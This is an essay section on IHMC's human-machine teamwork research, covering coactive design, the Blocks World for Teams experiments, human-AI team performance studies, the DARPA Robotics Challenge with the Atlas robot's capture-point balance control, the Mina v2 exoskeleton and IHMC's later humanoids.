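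Engineers need more than sound advice such as "be predictable" to build a robot. Matthew Johnson, an IHMC researcher, developed a more practical method with colleagues at IHMC and at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other in a joint task. Interdependence is "hard" when one partner cannot do something without the other, as when a robot that cannot open doors needs somebody to open them. It is "soft" when the partners could manage alone but do better with help, as when one person warns another to watch a step. Johnson and colleagues suspected that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence.

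Help also creates new work for the person being helped. A blind person with a guide dog no longer needs to see the way but has to tell the dog where to go. Designers who add a helpful function to a robot therefore have to ask what else the human partner must know or do.

The method is to fill in a table. For each part of a task, the designers list the abilities it requires, who could perform it, and who could help. They use colors to rate how well each partner could do so. Then they work out what each partner must be able to see, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that the engineer Terry Fong built for his doctoral research in 2001. It could steer around obstacles but was not always right about which ones it could drive over. Their row for that problem, turned on its side, comes to this:

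| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the subtask? | Avoiding obstacles while driving |
| What ability does it require? | Judging whether the robot can get past an obstacle |
| Can the robot do it? | Yes, but not reliably |
| Can the person help? | Yes, by making the judgment more reliable |
| What must the person see? | The obstacle |
| What must the person be able to predict? | That the robot will ask before it proceeds, if it needs help |
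| What must the person be able to direct? | Whether the robot drives on or goes around |

Fong met all three needs with a handheld computer. When the robot was unsure, it sent the operator a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined where it drove. If the operator took too long, the robot decided for itself.

The table is useful because it makes designers consider the person before they write the robot's software. Designers who thought only about autonomy might spend months improving the robot's eyesight and still give it no way to ask for help. Filling in the table still requires judgment, since the method doesn't define how reliable is reliable enough. IHMC used the method in the robot contest that DARPA began in 2012.

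### Blocks World for Teams

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested the idea behind the method in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, before Johnson published the full method. They expected a team's performance to rise at first as its machines became more autonomous and then to fall, because a person would lose track of what a very independent partner was doing. Many engineers, and the US Department of Defense in its plans for unmanned vehicles, assumed that more autonomy would improve a team's performance.

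The researchers used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams, in which a person and a software agent must deliver colored blocks in a set order. The blocks are scattered through nine rooms. Neither player can see the other, and each sees only the blocks in the room it is in. The researchers made the agent carry out every instruction without error, so that its mistakes could not explain the results. They also limited its communication to reporting when it had finished a task.

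Twenty-four students at Delft each played the game once at each of four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the student ordered every action, such as going to a room or picking up a block. At the second, a single command covered several actions. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find a color, and the agent chose which rooms to search. At the fourth, full autonomy, the student told the agent only to achieve the goal, and the agent also decided which block to look for or deliver.

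As the researchers predicted, the students found the agent less demanding as its autonomy increased, but also found it harder to know what it was doing. Under full autonomy, the agent got in the student's way at doorways far more often, and the two players wasted more time carrying blocks of the same color. Students lost ten blocks in the experiment, five of them under full autonomy. When asked which team had performed best, 63% chose delegated search and 17% chose full autonomy. The students also preferred delegated search by a statistically significant margin. One gave the reason "automatic, but still have control".

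The results for completion time, the main measure of performance, were less conclusive. Average times followed the predicted curve, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues stressed that full autonomy was not the fastest level for 83% of the students. But there were four levels, so about 75% of students would have been fastest at one of the other three even if autonomy made no difference. With 24 students, the gap between 75% and 83% is two people. In *RT4T*, a later workshop paper, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues reported the same p-value but summed up the experiment as showing that performance improved and then declined in time as well as in errors and preferences, which the results for time do not support.

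The experiment shows that a capable but silent partner causes confusion, and that people dislike working with one. But the researchers never tried a fully autonomous agent that told its partner what it was doing, so they did not show that full autonomy was to blame. A message such as "I'm getting the red one" might have prevented most of the duplicated work.

The same workshop paper contains some evidence for this. In another experiment, twelve people played the game in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of what they said was news about their own progress or where they had seen particular colors, though the teams could have finished without it. As the required order of the blocks became more complicated, players talked more, and more of the talk was about progress.

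### When the person is the weaker partner

In the block game, the person at least helped with the work. But in many real tasks the machine can do the whole job, and a human partner may only slow it down or overrule it when it is right.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, as Ford would expect, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Adding AI generally improved the result when the human was stronger, while adding a human generally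 made it worse when the AI was stronger. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine's answer over their own.

This is awkward for Ford because he judges the whole system by its performance, which favors removing the person if the AI does better alone. The experiments in the analysis used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and AI now does better alone on a wider range of tasks.

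IHMC's researchers have a partial answer. In many such experiments the AI makes a recommendation and the person accepts or rejects it, which is a crude form of teamwork. Someone who could see why the AI had flagged a review might overrule it less often when it was right. Coactive design also does not require a human partner for every subtask. If nobody can help with one, the designers mark the helper's column red and let the machine do it alone. Fong's time limit is a sensible way to deal with slowness, but whenever the operator is busy, the robot has to make the judgments it is bad at.

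But the table has no color for help that makes the result worse. A designer filling it in for hotel reviews would probably have written, wrongly, that a person could make the AI more reliable. Designers can find out whether help improves the result only by testing the machine alone, the person alone and the two together. Johnson's experiment did not include a test of the agent alone, so it could not show how much the students contributed.

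There can be good reasons to keep a person involved even when doing so reduces accuracy. A doctor can take responsibility for a diagnosis, and an operator can stop a machine that is pursuing the wrong goal. These reasons concern accountability and safety, whereas Ford has argued for teamwork mainly on grounds of performance.

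## Robots and exoskeletons

IHMC's robotics team publicly tested its ideas about teamwork in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that ran from 2012 to 2015. DARPA organized the contest after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The agency wanted robots that could close valves and flip switches in places where radiation kept people out.

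### Three rounds of the contest

The first round, in June 2013, took place in simulation. Each team controlled a virtual copy of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, and attempted three tasks five times each. Atlas had to get into a utility vehicle, drive it past obstacles and get out; walk over mud, hills and debris; and connect a hose to a spigot and open a valve. IHMC placed first of 22 teams with 52 of 60 points, according to its final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017). The team earned all 20 points for walking and 19 for the hose, but only 13 for driving.

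DARPA then gave the leading teams real Atlas robots. IHMC's was hydraulic, weighed 150 kg and stood 1.88 m tall, according to *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020). At the trials in Florida that December, teams had 30 minutes for each of eight tasks and could earn up to four points per task. The tasks were driving a vehicle, crossing rough ground, climbing a ladder, clearing debris, going through doors, cutting a shape out of a wall, closing valves and attaching a fire hose. IHMC came second with 20 of 32 points, behind the Japanese company Schaft with 27. It had decided early on not to prepare for driving, which would have taken too much time and money, and it never got around to practicing the ladder. During the valve task, the team forgot to make the robot stand up before walking, and a weak knee gave way.

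In the finals, held in California in June 2015, the robots had one hour to complete eight tasks in a row, each worth one point. They had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, perform a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. IHMC's Atlas, which the team called Running Man, fell twice on the first day and scored seven points. On the second day it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, then fell over while waving to the crowd. IHMC won $1 million for second place, behind the South Korean team KAIST, which finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds.

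### Keeping Atlas upright

IHMC had been working on balance for years before the contest. *Capture Point*, a 2006 paper by Jerry Pratt, John Carff and colleagues, gave engineers a way to calculate when and where a robot should step to avoid a fall. A capture point is a spot on the ground where the robot can step to bring itself to a complete stop. Pratt later led IHMC's contest team, and Carff operated its robot.

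The simplest version of the calculation treats the robot as a pendulum turned upside down. All its mass sits at one point, at a constant height z, on a weightless leg that can change length. When the mass is a horizontal distance x from the foot, gravity accelerates it away from the foot at (g/z)x, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the mass is moving toward the foot at speed v. What happens next depends on this quantity:

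½v² − ½(g/z)x²

If it is positive, the mass passes over the foot and keeps going. If it is negative, the mass stops short and falls back. If it is zero, the mass comes to rest directly above the foot. Setting it to zero gives the distance from the center of mass to the capture point:

x = v/ω, where ω = √(g/z)

For a center of mass 1 m above the ground and moving at 0.5 m/s, ω is √9.81, or about 3.13 per second. The capture point is therefore 0.5/3.13, or about 0.16 m, ahead of the center of mass, and doubling the speed would double that distance. If the robot's feet already cover the capture point, it can stop without stepping. Otherwise it has to put a foot there, and if the point is out of reach, it will need at least two steps.

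A real robot can also swing its upper body or arms, as a person does when teetering on a curb. This changes the speed of the center of mass, so the single capture point widens into a region and the robot has more places to step. In the contest, IHMC's software planned a smooth path for the capture point over the next three footsteps, and the center of mass followed. At each moment, it also calculated joint movements and foot forces that would keep the robot on this path without requiring more grip than the ground could provide.

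*Grounding the three dimensional divergent component of motion* (Schuller, 2026) still lists the capture point among the basic methods for generating a robot's movements. The capture point is the kind of principle that Hayes and Ford hoped AI would find when they wrote about flight. It applies to a stumbling person as well as a machine, and Pratt and colleagues derived it from a pendulum without modeling human muscles or nerves.

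### Operating a robot over a weak link

In the simulation round, the operator did all the planning and the software did all the balancing. This division was almost unavoidable because DARPA deliberately restricted the network connection between them. At the trials, DARPA switched between a connection of 1 megabit per second with a 0.1-second delay and one of 100 kilobits per second with a 1-second delay. In the pendulum model, the gap between the capture point and the place where the foot presses on the ground grows about 23-fold in a second if nothing corrects it, so with the longer delay, a 1 cm error would have grown to about 23 cm by the time the operator's command arrived.

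The simulation round had even tighter limits, as low as 64 bits per second in some runs. IHMC compressed the command for positioning a hand or foot to about 64 bits, so the operator could still send one each second. To reduce the data sent back to the operator, the computers at both ends kept the same three-dimensional map of the surroundings, and the robot's end sent only changes to it.

The operator chose where Atlas should go by dragging a ring across this map. The software then laid out footsteps and colored each one by how risky it looked, and the operator could move any of them. For jobs such as picking up the hose, the team recorded sequences of commands, with positions measured from the hose so that the commands still worked if the hose had moved. The screen showed each command before the robot carried it out, and the operator could adjust it, skip it or go back. In *IHMC's 'Running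 Man' is second best in robotics competition*, Carff said that operators on some other teams could only tell the robot to move, while he could first watch a virtual arm follow the planned path and check for collisions.

This applied coactive design, since the operator could see what the robot was going to do and change it. The Robot Report described the result as a "sliding scale of autonomy", in which the operator took over when the robot seemed stuck. Four people ran Atlas at the finals, but only Carff sent it commands. Duncan Calvert, a co-pilot, read from a checklist of mistakes made during practice, and Pratt and Matthew Johnson, the main author of coactive design, planned strategy.

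IHMC attributed its success to more than the interface, including long practice, the co-pilot, and software that kept running when one part crashed. In *IHMC’s experience competing in the Cybathlon compared to the DARPA robotics challenge*, Neuhaus (2017) gave particular credit to the operator, whose skill at video games made him by far the best operator at IHMC.

The finals offer a rough check on these explanations because seven teams used Atlas. Their scores ranged from zero to IHMC's eight points, so the robot alone did not determine the result. But it is hard to say how much coactive design contributed. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and found that the leading Atlas teams used autonomy in similar ways. Their operators pointed out objects and corrected footsteps, while the software handled balance.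 Two other Atlas teams scored seven, as IHMC did on its first day. A one-point lead is weak evidence that IHMC had the better method, although it does show that the method could beat strong competitors.

IHMC's Atlas robot first fell on the cinder blocks, after its operators ordered a long step forward and down without realizing that they needed to change its posture first. The trailing ankle reached its limit, the pressure moved to the front edge of the foot, and Atlas fell backward. The capture point calculation depends on the robot being able to keep pressing on the ground where it needs to, which the ankle prevented. The second fall, on the stairs, came from a programming error, the rush to finish, and probably damage from the first fall. The team fixed the error overnight and went more slowly the next day.

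Atkeson and colleagues thought that roboticists had spent too much effort on recovering from pushes and too little on errors made by robots and their operators. All top six teams had made a serious operator error. But the capture point also helped with such errors. Atkeson's own team adjusted it to account for forces from walls and tools and used it to detect trouble early, which prevented several falls.

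Atkeson and colleagues thought that none of the robots could have coped with Fukushima. IHMC likewise wrote that robots still lacked the balance, autonomy and ability to notice problems that disaster work required. Good cooperation with an operator had made up for these weaknesses during the contest. That supports Ford's belief in designing the person and machine together, but the team had months to rehearse a course it largely knew in advance.

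### Exoskeletons for people with paralysis

An exoskeleton is a powered frame worn on the body. In IHMC's exoskeletons, the machine moves the legs and the person keeps the balance. *Team IHMC at the 2020 Cybathlon* gives the medical reasons for building one. Wheelchairs are efficient, but people who use them for years without standing can suffer from weak bones, wasted muscles and pressure sores.

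Mina v2 was the third in a series of IHMC devices for people whose legs are paralyzed, after Mina v1 and the X1, which was developed with NASA. It has electric motors at the hips, knees and ankles and runs for about two and a half hours on a battery. It weighs 34 kg, and its frame transfers that weight to the ground. According to *Stability of Mina v2 for Robot-Assisted Balance and Locomotion*, the device holds the wearer's joints rigidly to a planned movement, and the wearer uses forearm crutches to stay upright. The wearer can therefore choose what to do next but has little influence over how a leg moves once a step has begun.

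IHMC built the Mina v2 exoskeleton for the 2016 Cybathlon in Zurich, a competition for people with disabilities who use advanced assistive devices. In the exoskeleton race, pilots had ten minutes for six everyday tasks, such as getting up from a sofa, walking up a ramp and through a door, and climbing stairs. IHMC's pilot, Mark Daniel, first walked in Mina v2 eight weeks before the team had to pack for the trip. The engineers had hoped to give it more flexible control, but they ran out of time. They settled on imperfect movements early and stopped changing them so that Daniel could learn what to expect. They also programmed the spacing of the stepping stones in advance, because choosing the length of each step would have taken him too long.

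Daniel skipped one task, a tilted path he had not trained for, completed the other five with 1 minute and 20 seconds to spare, and came second. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* describes another prototype, whose pilot came fifth after clearing only the sofa and the slalom in the race. Neuhaus, who worked on both of IHMC's contest teams, thought Mina v2's powered ankles, which no rival had, were a major factor in Daniel's result. He also credited Daniel's balance, strength and agility. He described the Cybathlon as an athletic challenge assisted by technology and the DARPA contest as a robotics challenge assisted by a human.

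Mina v2 is the closest thing at IHMC to Ford's pair of glasses. The team built it to Daniel's measurements, and it was useless without him. Medically, it is an orthosis because it supports limbs the wearer still has. But by the definitions Ford and colleagues gave for the mind in 2015, it would be partly a prosthesis, because it replaces leg movement the wearer has lost. Daniel also had to become more skillful to use it, whereas some aids let a skill fade. For most people, however, it could not replace a wheelchair. Neuhaus wanted a walking speed of about 1.5 m/s and help with balance. He estimated that full balance control would need at least six motors in each leg, and Mina v2 had three.

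### The case for a human shape

A humanoid is harder to reconcile with the advice to stop copying the bird. DARPA supplied Atlas for the contest, so IHMC did not have to choose a shape. The usual argument for a human shape, which also guided the contest's tasks, is that disasters happen in places built for people, where a robot has to use doors, stairs, vehicles and ordinary tools. Hayes and Ford could accept this argument because it concerns what the robot has to do, and legs may be the best way to climb stairs.

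But the contest gave reasons to doubt that a robot needs a fully human shape. Atlas was too big for the driver's seat, so IHMC had it drive the vehicle from the passenger side. The team clamped a handle to the steering wheel, fitted a second gas pedal and added a step for getting out. At the trials, the robot's fingered hands broke so often that the team replaced one or both with plain hooks for several tasks. Atkeson and colleagues pointed out that robots whose knees could bend backward did very well on the ladder.

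At the finals, the first- and third-placed robots combined limbs with wheels or tracks. The advantage depended on the ground, since some other wheeled robots avoided the stairs and tilted blocks, while every two-legged robot that reached the choice between blocks and loose debris took the blocks. Even so, the results support Hayes and Ford's approach of choosing each part for its function. A human shape is a reasonable starting point for a robot that works in buildings, but engineers should be ready to change it wherever something else works better.

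### Humanoids in 2026

IHMC has kept working on humanoids, now under Robert Griffin, whom *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024) names as head of the robotics team. Calvert, the co-pilot from 2015, wrote in a doctoral dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), that IHMC had moved from Atlas to its Nadia robot and then to Alex, a fully electric humanoid. It also used the H1-2, made by the Chinese company Unitree. By the spring of 2026, Alex could go through doors repeatedly without an operator's help and sort colored balls between two tables.

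The military paid for much of this work. In July 2024 Nadia explored a mock building in a demonstration for the Office of Naval Research. That office was one of Calvert's sponsors, through awards named Fast Behaviors and SquadBot, and he also worked under an agreement named Breaching. These names suggest a robot that would accompany a small group of troops and help them force their way into buildings. IHMC's rule against developing weapons would allow such a robot, even though it could help troops harm the people inside.

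Bomb disposal is a more comfortable example. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues, 2019), co-written by several IHMC researchers, describes a test in which NASA's Valkyrie robot crossed uneven ground, opened a car door, took out a suspected bomb and put it in a containment vessel. This was only a feasibility study, but the benefit is obvious. Even though it looks nothing like a tool, a robot like this extends a human technician's reach into a place where the technician might die.

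As the robots become more autonomous, the operator does less during a task and more beforehand. In Calvert's system, someone assembles a behavior from simple steps, such as walking to a door and turning its handle, and can edit those steps while the system is running. In January 2026 the team spent five days getting Alex to open and go through its first pull door. By late February the team could build a push-door behavior from scratch in a day. Calvert still wants operators to be able to observe, predict and direct the robot, the three needs in Johnson's coactive design table. He also used AI programs such as Claude and Codex extensively to develop the system and write about it, which is close to the amplification Ford had in mind.

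Learned control makes a robot's movements harder for its operator to predict. When a robot follows a written sequence, the operator can check the next movement in advance. A neural network trained by trial and error may produce good movements without a plan that anyone can inspect. Calvert included learned movements as single steps in a larger behavior, so an operator can still see which step comes next, though not necessarily how the robot will perform it. He also tried to add models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into actions. If such a model handled a whole task, the operator might have little to check except the result.

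After the finals, IHMC's contest team built behaviors that an operator could pause, correct and resume. In its report, the team wrote that the purpose was "not to remove the operator from the equation", but also that its ultimate goal was to complete the contest's tasks "completely autonomously". Autonomy is a sensible goal for work in a radioactive building, where the radio may fail. But operators who seldom have to intervene will get less practice, and the robot will need them mostly when something unusual has gone wrong. Carff succeeded in 2015 partly because he had spent weeks running the robot several times a day. Designers of more autonomous robots will have to find another way to keep their operators that skilled.
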